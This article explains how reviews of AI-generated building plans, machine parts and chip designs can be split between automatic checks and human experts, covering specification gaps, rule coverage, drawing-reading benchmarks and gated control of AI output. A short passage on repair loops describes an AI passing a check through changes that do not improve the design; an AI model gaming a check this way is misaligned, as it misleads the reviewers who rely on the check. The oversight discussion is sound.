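# Human review of AI-generated technical designs: what to check automatically and what to send to an expert

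## What reviewing a technical design involves

Design review means examining a technical design for faults before anyone builds it. Architects, engineers, permit offices and certifying bodies have long done this by reading drawings and calculations. AI systems now produce building plans, machine parts, circuit layouts and software faster than these people can review them. One response is to have programs check the routine requirements and have experts judge what the programs cannot.

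### Designs, and why people review them before building

A technical design describes something exactly enough for someone else to make it. The design of a house is a set of scaled drawings: floor plans, elevations (flat views of the outside walls) and sections (views of the building cut through). A tower also needs calculations, such as how far it will sway in wind and earthquakes. In software, the code itself is the design.

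The design for a machine part is usually a 3D model made with computer-aided design (CAD) software. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), a test of AI systems on CAD work, describes models that store the part's dimensions, the relations between them and the order of the modelling steps, as well as its shape. When an engineer changes one dimension in such a model, whatever depends on it changes too. A part can therefore look right on screen and still contain a wrong dimension or a broken dependency.

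Chip engineers start from written requirements, turn them into code that describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock, and end with a layout, the file of shapes from which a factory makes the chip. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that sending a layout to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars each time, so nobody can plan on fixing bugs after production. The paper adds that, by common estimates, checking accounts for more than half of a chip's development cost.

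Buildings are less forgiving still. A programmer can throw away a faulty program and generate another within seconds, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, point out, and nobody can do that with a building. (The comparison flatters software a little. A fault in code that already controls a pump or a payment system does its harm before anyone regenerates anything.)

Full expert review is slow, partly because experts ask questions and then wait for the answers. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, submitted an AI-generated foundation design for a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. Its panel sent back three rounds of formal questions, even though it was reviewing only one design, at the concept stage. The questions first covered the overall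 reasoning behind the design and its basic stability, then strength and fatigue, and finally the moorings and the platform's behaviour in extreme weather.

### Meeting the requirements and suiting the purpose

Reviewers do two jobs, which engineers call verification and validation. NASA's text on systems engineering uses "verification" for proving that a product conforms to its requirements. Validation concerns whether the requirements describe the right product. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions, which appear in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" (verification) and "am I building the right product?" (validation).

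If a building code sets a minimum width for stairs, a program can check a house plan against it, as can anyone with a scale ruler. To judge whether the stair suits the house, somebody has to imagine people living there. A stair that is wide enough may still come down into the kitchen, so that if a fire starts at the stove, the people asleep upstairs have to walk towards it to get out. It may have a turn at the top that is too tight for a wardrobe, or begin one step from the door of a small child's bedroom. Codes cover some of these problems, with rules about exits for example, and how much of a code a program can check varies a good deal.

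Even width is harder to check than it looks. A requirement is a condition that a design must meet, as written in a code, standard, contract or brief, usually in ordinary language. A program needs a formal rule, which is a version of all or part of the requirement that is precise enough for a computer to evaluate. Suppose a requirement sets the clear width that people can walk through, but the rule measures from wall to wall. A stair with 920 millimetres between its walls and a handrail that takes up 60 of them passes the rule, even though its clear width of 860 millimetres is too narrow to meet the requirement. The difference between a formal rule and the requirement it represents is called a specification gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own benchmark. They call its automatic checks proxies for the intended engineering requirements and say that a good score does not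 certify a part as ready for manufacture.

A design can also meet every listed requirement and still not do its job. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra twelve written descriptions to turn into 3D models. Six described a shape and six described a function. All twelve results met the listed requirements, and eleven also passed a separate test that their solids were geometrically valid. Typical errors still included gaps where a structure should have been continuous, loose or disconnected drive parts that could not transmit motion, and components that did nothing. The listed requirements did not cover these faults. Twelve cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

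### The parts of a divided review

A divided review has three parts: automatic checks, a rule for selecting the cases a person must see, and an expert who decides those cases. An automatic check is a program that tests a design against a formal rule and returns pass, fail or undecided. Flagging a case means marking it for a person to decide. The gate is the point where a design moves forward, goes back for repair or goes to a person, depending on the results of the checks.

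A program might measure the stair width on every plan. A plan with a stair 850 millimetres wide would go back to the designer without expert review. If the program cannot determine whether a line is a wall or a handrail, it would return "undecided" and the plan would go to an expert. The flagging rule can also depend on factors besides the check's result. For example, a permit office might flag every house with bedrooms on the top floor and only one way down, however wide the stair, because a mistake there could kill people.

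For example, *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI coding agent (a language model that plans its own steps and runs software tools) to design robot hands that can turn an object between their fingers. Each candidate had to pass up to seven tests, with the less demanding ones placed early where possible. The early tests checked whether the file described a possible hand and whether any parts overlapped. In the last and most demanding test, a controller learned to use the hand. When a candidate failed, the agent changed one group of parameters and reran the less demanding tests.

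A case went to a human in four situations:

- clearing one gate would have undone an earlier success
- a set number of attempts had brought no improvement
- the evidence conflicted
- the next step lay outside the limits that the human had set

The human then received at most three options, each with its expected cost and the risk of undoing earlier progress. This divides the work clearly, but the human's task is fairly light, because choosing the next step for a research design is easier than judging whether a family could escape a house fire.

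### Missed faults and false alarms

Any such arrangement makes two kinds of error: missed faults, which a check or reviewer lets through, and false alarms, which are flags or rejections where nothing was wrong. The counts below are invented to show how the two relate. The example has 1,000 house plans, 50 of which have something wrong with the stair, and every plan is either flagged for an expert or released without expert review.

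| | Stair faulty | Stair sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for an expert | 40 | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Released without an expert | 10 (missed faults) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The automation rate, the share of cases released without a person deciding them, is 86.5% here. The system released ten plans with a faulty stair, and whether that is a good result depends on which total one divides by. The ten are one in five of all the plans with a faulty stair, but only about 1.2% of the released plans. The expert sees mostly false alarms, since 95 of the 135 flagged plans, or 70%, are fine.

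A stricter flagging rule misses fewer faults but flags more sound plans. Suppose the office flags 200 more plans and six of the ten missed faults are among them. The expert now reads 335 plans instead of 135, and 194 of the extra 200 are sound. Whether finding six more faulty stairs justifies the extra hours depends on how much harm a faulty stair can do to people. If no check covers stair placement, a stricter width threshold will catch misplaced stairs only by luck. The expert can also miss faults that were flagged. Overlooking one in eight lets another five through, and over-reliance, the habit of accepting an automatic result that one's own examination would have shown to be wrong, can make that worse.

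Published figures need the same care with totals. Jiang and colleagues built a system in which a physics simulation alone decides whether a structural design meets the code. When they had a language model decide instead and changed nothing else, 58.43% of the designs it accepted did not meet the code. Like the 1.2% above, this is a share of accepted designs, so it does not measure how many sound designs the language model rejected.

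### What AI systems can design in late 2026

AI systems now produce designs that professionals take seriously in very different fields. In October 2026, the architect Gallagher gave thirteen models his rough sketches for a simple house (*AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, 2026). The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, drew a construction set that he judged good enough for a building permit, after he had given it written comments and two rounds of corrections marked on the drawings. No model released before September drew the floor plans without significant layout errors. In November, *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026) reported that AI agents had reworked an open-source processor core that people had developed for more than a decade. The agents ran for less than a month without human intervention, though the researchers had spent many months building the set-up. They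 made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard benchmark but increased its chip area by a third. The wind-turbine foundation, from August, needed 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a design by human engineers. The China Classification Society granted it approval in principle, but it still has to go through detailed design and fabrication checks.

This ability also means more designs to review. Krishna and colleagues' agent turned a 219-word brief into several versions of a small processor in 12 hours. Yu and colleagues' program can score 12 to 30 candidates an hour, and they call it economically and logistically infeasible to send every one to a classification society. They are surely right, but most candidates never leave the computer, and only a design that somebody means to build needs an expert's full attention. The harder problem is that finished designs are also becoming easier to produce,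 and every correction gives the reviewer a new version to read. Gallagher needed two rounds of markup for one simple house. A permit office that receives ten times as many sets of plans has to hire more reviewers or read each set less closely.

Whether a divided review would help that office depends on three things. The first is which parts of a design a program can check and which it never checks. The second is which designs the office should flag, since each flag takes an expert's time and no one reads the designs that aren't flagged. The third is whether the split leads to fewer bad stairs being built when the programs are real ones and the experts are tired.

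## Which requirements can be turned into automatic checks

A program can check a requirement only after someone has turned it into a formal rule and found a way to extract the necessary facts from the design. Most of the evidence on how often this works comes from building codes, which researchers have been trying to computerise since the 1960s.

### From a sentence to a working check

Turning a sentence in a code into a working check takes five steps: interpret the sentence, write the formal rule, extract the facts it needs from the design, evaluate the rule on those facts, and report the result. Approved Document M, the official guidance on access to buildings in England, recommends a corridor width of 1.8 metres but allows 1.2 metres where the corridor has unobstructed passing places of 1.8 by 1.8 metres. A corridor is easy to measure, but each of the five steps can still go wrong when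 turning this guidance into a check.

Somebody first has to decide how far apart the passing places may be, and whether a row of chairs obstructs one. Experienced officers usually have an answer, but they may never have written it down, and another officer may have a different one. *A knowledge representation approach in BIM rule requirement analysis* (Solihin and Eastman, 2016) draws on the development of CORENET ePlanCheck, Singapore's national system for checking building plans. Interpretation took up to 30% of the time needed to implement a rule there, and some rules went through several revisions because the reviewers read them differently.

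The developers who then wrote the formal rules had not taken part in the interpretation. They worked from written explanations and diagrams, and Solihin and Eastman describe many cases where meaning was lost between the analyst, the developer and the tester. For example, a developer who had only the dimensions might write a rule that accepts a passing place at the dead end of a corridor, where nobody needs to pass.

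Next, the program needs facts about the design. If the design arrives as a drawing, the program has to work out which lines are walls and which are doors. Many architects instead produce a building information model (BIM), a 3D model in which every object has a label and a list of properties, so the program can look up every door and its width. Even in such a model, a passing place is just a wider part of a corridor, so the program has to find it from the geometry. Escape routes are likewise difficult because the standard file format for building models does not represent them explicitly. Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings*, complain that earlier research dismissed rules about escape routes.

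Evaluation can fail even when the rule and the model both look right. *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used Solibri, a widely used commercial program for checking building models, to check corridor widths in a planned health centre. Solibri flagged the doors as inaccessible, and the researchers could not see why. They guessed that the software treated doors as obstacles in the corridor, or that the corridors' irregular shapes did not fit its built-in rule. These false alarms were noticed, but a real fault missed for the same reason would have produced no flag for anyone to investigate.

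Errors can arise even in the last step, reporting. Warren (2019), in *Parametric modelling in construction*, wrote the corridor sentence into Solibri as two sets of nested tests that he considered logically equivalent, with the conditions in a different order. They gave different results because the program reported only the last condition that a corridor had passed. (As Warren words them, the two versions also differ for a corridor exactly 1.2 metres wide, which only one of them accepts.) Careful testing would have caught the problem, but in Warren's survey of 92 people in the industry, a small and now old sample, most either had no system for validating new checking rules or had a voluntary one.

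An undecided result is more useful if it comes with a reason. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), who work for a Singapore government agency, give their checks five possible results: pass, fail, "not applicable", an alert that the model lacks information the rule needs, and a request for a manual check when geometry is not enough to decide, as with a staircase that has an ambiguous shape.

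### Four classes of rule

In 2015 Solihin and Eastman sorted building rules into four classes by what a program needs to evaluate them. The first three examples below come from the healthcare documents that Soliman-Junior and colleagues studied, and the fourth is an illustration.

| Class | What the program needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit data | One or a few facts already in the model | A shared hospital room should have no more than four beds |
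| 2. Simple derived values | A value calculated from those facts | A children's play area needs 2 square metres per child, with one child for every ten waiting places and room for at least three |
| 3. Extended data structure | Information that the program must first assemble into a new structure | A staff rest room should hold 40% of the staff at once |
| 4. Proof of solution | Evidence that the design performs as required | Everyone can get out before smoke fills the escape route |

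The program counts objects to check the beds, and must also do some arithmetic to check the play area. The rest room is harder because the number of staff is not a property of any room, so the program has to combine the layout with information about the building's staff. A limit on the walking distance to an exit probably belongs in class 3 too, since the program must build a network of rooms and doors before it can find the shortest way out.

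A plan alone doesn't show whether a design meets a class 4 rule, so the applicant has to submit a calculation, a simulation or a test result. According to Zhang and colleagues, Solihin and Eastman think a program can check such a rule if the evidence is acceptable. Jiang and colleagues used a physics simulation to judge structural designs, which shows that this can work well where engineers agree on the method. In the smoke example, a program can easily confirm that the simulated escape took less time than the limit. A fire engineer has to judge whether the simulated fire started in a plausible place and whether the simulated people included anyone in a wheelchair.

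### How much of a real rulebook fits

Soliman-Junior and colleagues split five UK documents on healthcare buildings into 3,816 requirements. They judged 49.7% of them subjective, meaning that experts could reasonably disagree about whether a design complied. They could not state 53% as logical rules. The other 1,801 could be stated as rules that a computer could in principle evaluate, and about 99% of these were simple, with 94% in class 1 and 5% in class 2. The remaining 1% fell into class 3. None fell into class 4, probably because these documents deal mainly with rooms, equipment and access, while other documents cover structure and fire.

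Whether a requirement gave a quantity was a fairly good guide to whether it could be turned into an automatic check. Of the requirements that gave a quantity, 97% were objective, compared with 26% of those expressed only in words. But many requirements without numbers can still be checked, such as a ban on connecting doors between neighbouring examination rooms.

The count of 1,801 looks somewhat too high. One requirement that the researchers classed as translatable is that designers consider lighting with movement sensors in toilets and washrooms. A program can check only whether the model contains such lighting, so a designer who considered sensors and sensibly rejected them would meet the requirement but fail the check. Here the specification gap produces a false alarm, whereas in the handrail example it let a narrow stair pass.

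Software also can't run every requirement that can be stated as a logical rule. In the document on primary and community care buildings, the researchers found 782 requirements and could state 419 as logical rules, but Solibri could handle only 221, or 28% of the total. The other 198 failed because of the software. Solibri supplied about 50 rule templates, by Warren's count, and although users could adjust them, many requirements had a logical form that no template fitted. Whether a rule can be run today therefore depends on the checking software and on what the designer put in the model, as well as on the requirement's wording. If the architect drew the beds as plain boxes, software checking the rule about four beds per room will find no beds and may pass every room.

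Almost half of those 221 requirements were about floor areas, and another fifth were about whether a room contained the right equipment. On the planned health centre, the area check found that one treatment room and three consulting rooms were too small.

The 28% figure is an upper limit on rule coverage, the share of requirements that automatic checks test at all. It comes from one document in one country and from software at least five years old. It also counts a rule about the size of a store room as much as a rule about wheelchair access, so checking 28% of the requirements might address far more or far less than 28% of the harm that violations could cause.

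### Language models as rule writers

Language models are well suited to turning written rules into automatic checks, because they can write a new program for each rule instead of choosing from templates. Anand and colleagues tested this on ten requirements from Singapore's codes. For each requirement, experts wrote a plain-language interpretation and labelled the relevant parts of two building models with the correct results. AI agents then planned a checking program, wrote it, ran it on the first building model, compared its results with the experts' labels and revised it, for up to 30 rounds. The second building model, which contained different elements and a few unfamiliar variations, served as the test. Across the ten requirements, the test models had 270 labelled elements.

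The score was the number of elements on which the program and the expert agreed, divided by the number that either had labelled. Averaged over four language models, it rose from 0.47 for a single agent working from the requirement alone to 0.85 for the full procedure. The best models scored 0.95 or higher, and the weakest scored little more than half that. The most expensive set-up cost about six dollars per requirement. Anand and colleagues scored the best version of each program that a run produced, which slightly inflates the results, and they tested only ten of Singapore's thousands of requirements.

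At 0.95, one element in twenty is still wrong. An engineer can read a written program, find the mistake and correct it once, which is an advantage over a language model that judges each building afresh. Until the mistake is corrected, the program repeats it on every building it checks.

The experiment leaves out the first of the five steps, since experts had already interpreted the requirements. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, start from the clauses themselves. They had 732 Singapore clauses, each paired with a human-written skeleton of a checking program, which names the program's parts and shows how they fit together but leaves the details empty. They trained a small language model on 664 of the pairs and tested it on the other 68. Its skeletons were closer to the human ones than those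 of leading general models, which were given only a few examples and still made errors in both structure and meaning. The small model had an advantage, though, because some test clauses also appeared in the training set with different skeletons, and some test skeletons appeared there with different clauses. Even when a skeleton matches the human one perfectly, the finished check can be wrong, for example by measuring the wrong width, because the skeleton doesn't include those details.

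GPT-3.5 scored about 70% at translating building regulations into a formal legal notation in an early experiment that Shi and colleagues cite. The score combined how much of the correct rule the model found with how much of its output was correct. The studies use different measures, so the figures of 70% and 95% don't establish a trend. It seems clear that writing a checking program from a good interpretation now takes little effort, but producing the interpretation still takes a lot.

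### What models get wrong on drawings

Many designs still reach the reviewer as drawings, so the review depends on reading them correctly. Three benchmarks measure how well models do this. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tests models on counting doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets in 120 floor plans, and on 192 questions about other building drawings. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,281 mechanical drawings with 20,778 questions, about a tenth of them reserved for testing. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 377 questions about 107 complete sheets, and the answers often depend on details in several places.

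| Task | Source | Best score by a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Text and tables on mechanical drawings | Kou and colleagues | 98% |
| Dimensions and annotations | Kou and colleagues | 88% |
| Anomalies, including errors that experts planted | Kou and colleagues | 78% |
| Matching different views of the same part | Kou and colleagues | 62% |
| Questions on complete mechanical sheets | Li and colleagues | 59% |
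| Questions on complete architectural sheets | Li and colleagues | 49% |

On the floor plans, models often counted doors or windows correctly only 40% to 55% of the time, though the best answered questions about printed text with 95% accuracy. Kou and colleagues also trained a small model for mechanical drawings. It scored 91% on dimensions and 87% on anomalies, but only 64% on matching views. None of these tests separately scores tolerances, the permitted deviations from a dimension, which are very important for making the part.

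Some of the scores are probably too high. For many of their questions, Kou and colleagues took the answer that several language models agreed on as the correct one and threw out the questions where the models disagreed, which must have removed many hard ones. Other scores are probably too low by now, since none of the three tests included this autumn's strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Even so, 88% accuracy on single dimensions would lead to frequent errors in checks that need several. If a check needs five dimensions and a model reads each correctly nine times in ten, it gets all five right only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

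Plain misreading accounts for a minority of the mistakes. When Li and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers by the stage at which they went wrong, only 12.1% came from misreading a number, symbol or word. In another 17.2%, the model read the detail plausibly but attached it to the wrong object. The largest group, 47.3%, had the right objects but the wrong relation between them, such as which spaces connect or which way a path runs. In the remaining 23.4%, the model failed when putting the evidence together. *MMArch* (2026), a test of architectural reasoning, sorted every failure by every model. Perception errors made up 20.3%, and more than a third came from wrongly combining the evidence with a principle. *Enginuity* (2026) tested models on diagrams from US military service manuals. They located between 61% and 87% of the parts, but their answers to questions about the diagrams scored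 only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5.

Still, average accuracy rose from 36% to 49% when Li and colleagues gave four models four overlapping close-ups along with the full sheet. This gain is a little hard to reconcile with the 12.1%. Perhaps models that see the lines clearly also follow them better from one room to the next.

It helps reviewers to distinguish between misreading the drawing and misunderstanding the rule. A clearer drawing or a building model fixes a misreading, but only someone who knows the code can fix a misunderstanding. Test scores often don't separate the two errors. Kondratenko and colleagues told their AI models to count a double door as two doors, count French doors as windows and ignore sliding closet doors. A model that reports one door too few may have missed a door, or it may have recognized a double door but counted it as one, as most people would.

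*Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (2026) comes closer to separating them, because the system it tests answers questions from a building model and does not have to read drawings. Of 679 answers, 135 (19.9%) were wrong or only partly right. The share was 14% for questions about the building model, 25% for questions that asked for a compliance check, and 28% for questions about what a rule requires. Many errors therefore remain even when the system does not have to read drawings. The most common fault was an incomplete answer, which can be hard for a reviewer to spot because everything in it may be true.

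Chen and Cheng (2026), in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*, propose separating data extraction from rule checking. AI would extract dimensions, symbols and notes, and record where it found each one on the drawing. Ordinary software would then apply rules that engineers had approved, with no language model involved in the verdict, and uncertain or critical findings would go to an engineer. If the check rejects a shaft, the engineer can see which diameter the AI read and which rule the software applied, and so quickly find out which was wrong. The arrangement is sensible but still mostly a plan. Chen and Cheng tried parts of it on values that people had copied from drawings by hand, and they state that no one has yet measured the accuracy of such a system from end to end.

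When an AI system generates the design, an office can avoid much of the difficulty of reading drawings by asking for the building model as well. A program can then read the data the system stored instead of inferring it from a picture. The check still depends on correct labels, and a cupboard can be mislabeled as a bedroom in a generated model just as it can in a drawing.

### Writing regulations for people and computers

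Translating building regulations into automatic checks takes a lot of effort because they weren't written for computers. Chip factories, however, issue their layout rules in a form that programs can run. Some researchers want building regulators to do something similar by drafting each regulation in ordinary language and as a formal rule at the same time.

*Exploring the potential of parallel drafting of building regulations* reports interviews with regulators around the world about this idea. They expected it to produce better regulations with fewer inconsistencies. This makes sense, because a drafter who has to define "corridor" for a computer will notice if another chapter defines it differently. They also said that existing laws are hard to change and that the work would take a lot of time and money. The study adds that people in many countries have made real progress on automatic checking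 without involving the bodies that write the law. The formal rules used in those checks are therefore someone else's interpretation of the law. In interviews for *The Challenge of Automated Compliance Checking* (Fuchs, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), regulators and specialists said their main difficulties included ambiguous terms, inconsistencies, and balancing human oversight with decisions by algorithms.

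Dimyadi et al. (2020) describe a machine-readable version of New Zealand's building code in which a unique key links each formal rule to the legal provision it came from. An applicant whose plan fails a rule can use the key to look up the provision, and a regulator who amends a provision can find every rule that depends on it. Requirements change often. One of the English healthcare documents that Zhang and colleagues mention lasted only from 2013 to 2016 before a new version replaced it. When rules are written directly into software, an expert has to revise them after each change.

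The main objection to this is that vague wording is sometimes deliberate. Soliman-Junior and colleagues distinguish between vagueness that comes from careless drafting and vagueness that a requirement needs. "Adequate sound insulation" is careless wording, because engineers can measure sound and another health service document already gives acceptable levels. A requirement for a "safe and secure" children's play area needs to be vague, because no instrument measures those qualities and the wording leaves designers free to find a good solution for each building.

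*Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), however, describes an earlier comparison of apartments in Sydney, where planning rules were more prescriptive, and Melbourne, where officials had more discretion. The comparison suggested that measurable standards were more likely to produce consistently good daylight, storage and use of space. It covered only five buildings in each city, and the cities differ in more than their planning rules. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about discretion, which can also let a developer argue that a dark bedroom is acceptable.

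Daylight and storage, however, can be measured, so the case for numbers is strongest there. A regulator could set measurable minimums for them, describe the play area in ordinary words, and mark in the text which requirements a program may decide, as Soliman-Junior and colleagues recommend. A play area could have the required fence height and be within a maximum distance of the reception desk, yet still open onto the car park. A formal rule based on those two measurements would therefore be inadequate, though regulators will be tempted to write one.

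## How an automatic gate passes or rejects a design

Once an office has working checks, its gate can apply them to each AI-generated design. Usually, a design goes forward only if it passes every check. If it fails, it goes back to the AI with the results, and the AI gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. If the design still fails, a person takes over.

This kind of gate treats the AI as an untrusted source. If the AI draws a house and reports that the stair has a clear width of 900 millimetres, the gate measures the stair in the drawing instead of relying on that figure. Its decision doesn't depend on the model's reputation or its explanation of the design, however persuasive.

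### What the gate guarantees

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, states exactly what such a gate can promise. Call the input to the job *i* (the brief, the site and so on) and the AI's design *o*. The formal rule *S* is either true or false for each pair of input and design. A check is sound if it accepts a pair only when the rule is true for it. If the gate admits only what a sound check accepts, then for every valid input and every design:

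*o* is admitted ⇒ *S*(*i*, *o*) is true

Every design the gate passes satisfies the formal rule, whether a good or a bad AI system produced it. This guarantee applies to each design, not just to the average.

A sound check can still reject good designs. Even a check that rejects every design is sound, because it never passes a bad one. The input also has to be valid, since a check written for metres will run normally on measurements in feet but return wrong results. And someone has to show that the check is sound, by mathematical proof where possible and otherwise by testing and review. It helps if the AI that produces the design doesn't also write the check, because an AI that misreads a building code when it draws a stair will probably misread it the same way when it writes the program that measures the stair.

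The specification gap is the main way a faulty design can pass the gate. A check that correctly measures the distance from wall to wall will always pass the stair with the 60-millimetre handrail, because it ignores the handrail. Engineers can sometimes prove that a check matches its formal rule, but Tan points out that proof cannot in general show that the formal rule matches a requirement written in ordinary language. People have to judge that, and their approval of a rule doesn't show that they judged correctly.

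Because of this gap, the quality of the AI still matters. Suppose a good AI system produces 100 stairs, of which 60 meet the requirement and pass, three pass the formal rule without meeting the requirement, and 37 fail. The gate admits 63 stairs, and one in 21 of them is bad. Suppose a poor system also produces 100 stairs, of which six meet the requirement and pass, three pass the formal rule without meeting the requirement, and 91 fail. The gate now admits nine stairs, and a third of them are bad, even though it applied the formal rule correctly both times. An office should therefore record how many candidates its gate rejects, because a high rejection rate is a reason to look more closely at the few that passed.

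The same arithmetic is a reason to limit the number of repair attempts. An AI that receives the result "clear width 860 millimetres, fail" and is allowed 200 more attempts will almost certainly pass eventually, but some of the changes that satisfy the check will not improve the stair.

### Five arrangements, and the order of the questions

Few engineering jobs are suited to an automatic gate from start to finish. Tan proposes breaking a job into units of work and assigning each unit to one of five arrangements.

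| Arrangement | Who or what produces the result | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | AI | Every admitted result satisfies the formal rule, if the check is sound |
| Statistical gate | AI | The error rate among admitted results stays under a set limit, with a stated confidence |
| Human decision | AI writes a draft that a person accepts or rejects, or a person decides with AI advice | An authorized person released the result |
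| Established tool | Existing software, without AI | The tool still does the work, on inputs that suit it |
| No AI | Usually people | No AI output went into the result |

A deterministic gate always gives the same design the same verdict. A statistical gate scores the design and compares the score with a threshold calibrated on many similar cases.

To place a unit, an engineer works through these questions and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

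1. Does an established tool already do this job, and would AI add nothing worth having? If so, keep the tool.
2. Can AI contribute something useful here, and do the rules permit it? If not, leave AI out.
3. May the AI's output itself become the result? If not, a person decides, with AI advice.
4. Is there an approved formal rule, and a working check with good evidence that it is sound? If so, use a deterministic gate.
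5. Is there an approved formal rule, and a gate calibrated on a recurring kind of case? If so, use a statistical gate.
6. If none of these applies, a person accepts or rejects the AI's draft.

If evidence for the chosen arrangement is missing, or nobody has yet named the person who will decide, the office keeps using its old process.

In a house design, beam calculations would probably stop at question 1, because engineers already have reliable software for them. The stair's dimensions would reach question 4, and an automatic gate would check them. Deciding where the stair should come down is a separate unit of work that no formal rule covers, so it would reach question 6, and an architect would judge the AI's proposal.

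Under this order, AI has to offer something that existing tools don't. A unit stays with a person until a program that can check it exists, even if somebody could write that program next month. One-off work can't go to a statistical gate because there are no similar cases to calibrate the gate on.

Most of the answers are still matters of judgement, and Tan concedes that two teams could divide the same job differently. Whether a manager finds that AI adds value will depend on how keen or cautious they are about it, though they at least have to write down why. The arrangements don't form a ranking either, because a perfect check of one dimension is not obviously better than an architect's fallible look at the whole stair. The human arrangement ensures only that the right person makes the decision, and that decision may be wrong.

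### The wing spar

Tan tried the scheme on a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. The segment had stiffeners and holes to save weight. In the computer model, one end stays clamped while a load pushes the other end up and then down.

The analysis had 17 units of work. Only one, writing the CAD program that generates the spar's geometry, went through a deterministic gate. Established tools handled six others, including solving for the stresses. Tan accepted or rejected AI drafts in four and made the decisions with AI advice in the remaining six. Tan set the rules, tolerances and tools before the run began.

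Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program without seeing the gate's code or the reference program that an engineer had adopted. The gate ran Claude's program, required it to produce exactly one geometry file in metres, then reloaded that file and measured its faces, outlines, holes, stiffeners, areas and overall size. Tan had already tested the gate on 32 prepared cases, including deliberately damaged versions of the reference program, and it gave the expected result on all of them. Claude's program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If Claude had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program and run it through the same gate. If that program had also failed, the work would have stopped.

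The stresses were less simple to check because software computes them by dividing the part into a mesh of small elements. If a finer mesh gives a noticeably different answer, the result is not yet reliable. Tan's rule therefore required the stress to be under the limit and to change by no more than 5% between a medium mesh of 12,152 elements and a fine one of 47,046.

| Part of the spar | Stress, medium mesh (MPa) | Stress, fine mesh (MPa) | Change, as a share of the fine value |
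|---|---|---|---|
| Flange (the strip along an edge) | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% |
| Stiffener | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% |
| Web (the plate between the flanges) | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% |

Even on the fine mesh, the stress in the flange was only 53% of the 469 megapascals allowed, so a rule that checked only the limit would have passed it. Because the stress had not settled between meshes, the program returned "not converged" for all four stress clauses, which covered two load levels in each direction, and sent them for human judgement. The spar passed the check for buckling, the sudden sideways collapse of a slender part, in the same run. It could take 4.8 times the load before buckling, against a required 1.5, and that figure changed by only about 0.1% between the meshes.

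Another rise of 64 megapascals would still leave the flange far below the limit, but two meshes don't show where the stress would stop rising. At a sharp corner in an idealized model, the computed stress can keep increasing with every refinement. Tan's rule excluded the area around the spar's clamped end, where a misleading peak was expected. The highest remaining stress was at a corner of the loaded end, where the model applies the force through a perfectly rigid connection. The rule did not allow for a misleading peak there, and a person had approved it with this specification gap.

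After recording the verdicts, Tan rechecked the flange without the last 20 centimetres at each end. The stress there changed by about 0.2%, so the middle of the flange is probably fine. The stress in the stiffener still changed by about 13% when Tan left out the elements nearest the flanges. Tan didn't change any verdicts based on these results, and any corrected rule will have to wait for a new run. That restraint is more impressive than the 23 passes, because a team with a deadline would be tempted to widen the excluded area until the result stopped changing.

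The run shows that someone can carry out the scheme on a real analysis, and that rules set in advance can withhold a pass even when the numbers look good. It provides almost no evidence of how often AI-written CAD programs pass. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of 5%. No bad design reached the gate during the run, and the repair loop never started. Tan devised the scheme, approved the rules and made the human decisions. Tan also had no comparable manual analysis to show whether the scheme saved time.

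### Undecided cases and unexamined ones

If the stress check could only pass or fail the spar, either result would have been wrong. A pass would have hidden an unreliable number, while a fail would have sent the spar back for repair, where the AI might well have thickened the flange and added weight to the wing because of a problem in the mesh. A gate with only two verdicts has to count every unknown case as a pass or a failure. Some of those passes will be missed faults, and some of those failures will be false alarms, which can lead the repair loop to spoil a sound design.

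The third verdict, "undecided", takes up a person's time. A programmer who worries about blame can write a check that returns it for anything slightly awkward, which leaves the expert with nearly all the work. The conditions for returning it therefore need to be as definite as the 5% tolerance and set in advance. A known weakness in the method can also be a condition. Tan compared the simple stress analysis with a more exact one, and the two agreed to within 5%. The comparison still went to a person for judgement because Tan had declared before the run that one of its assumptions lacked support.

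Dividing a review between a program and an expert can also leave parts of a requirement that neither checks, whereas a case marked "undecided" at least reaches someone. Suppose a code requires stairs to be safe to use. A program checks their width and the height of each step, and the office asks its architect to concentrate on what the program can't judge, such as where the stair comes down. There is a low beam above the fourth step, but the program has no rule about headroom. The architect sees "stair dimensions: pass" and doesn't check the headroom either. An architect who had read the whole drawing without any program might well have noticed the beam, so in this case the divided review is worse than the ordinary one.

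Tan explains that dividing a review between formal rules and human judgement works if the two together cover the entire requirement. No one checks any part that falls outside both. Someone therefore has to argue that nothing is left out, and that is a judgement no program can prove.

Offices can make these gaps easier to see by listing every part of a requirement with either a check or a person's name beside it. In the healthcare document where software could check at most 28% of the requirements, most lines would have a name. It also helps to report the measurements, such as "clear width 920 millimetres, step height 180 millimetres", because an architect who sees them is more likely to wonder about the headroom than one who sees only "pass".

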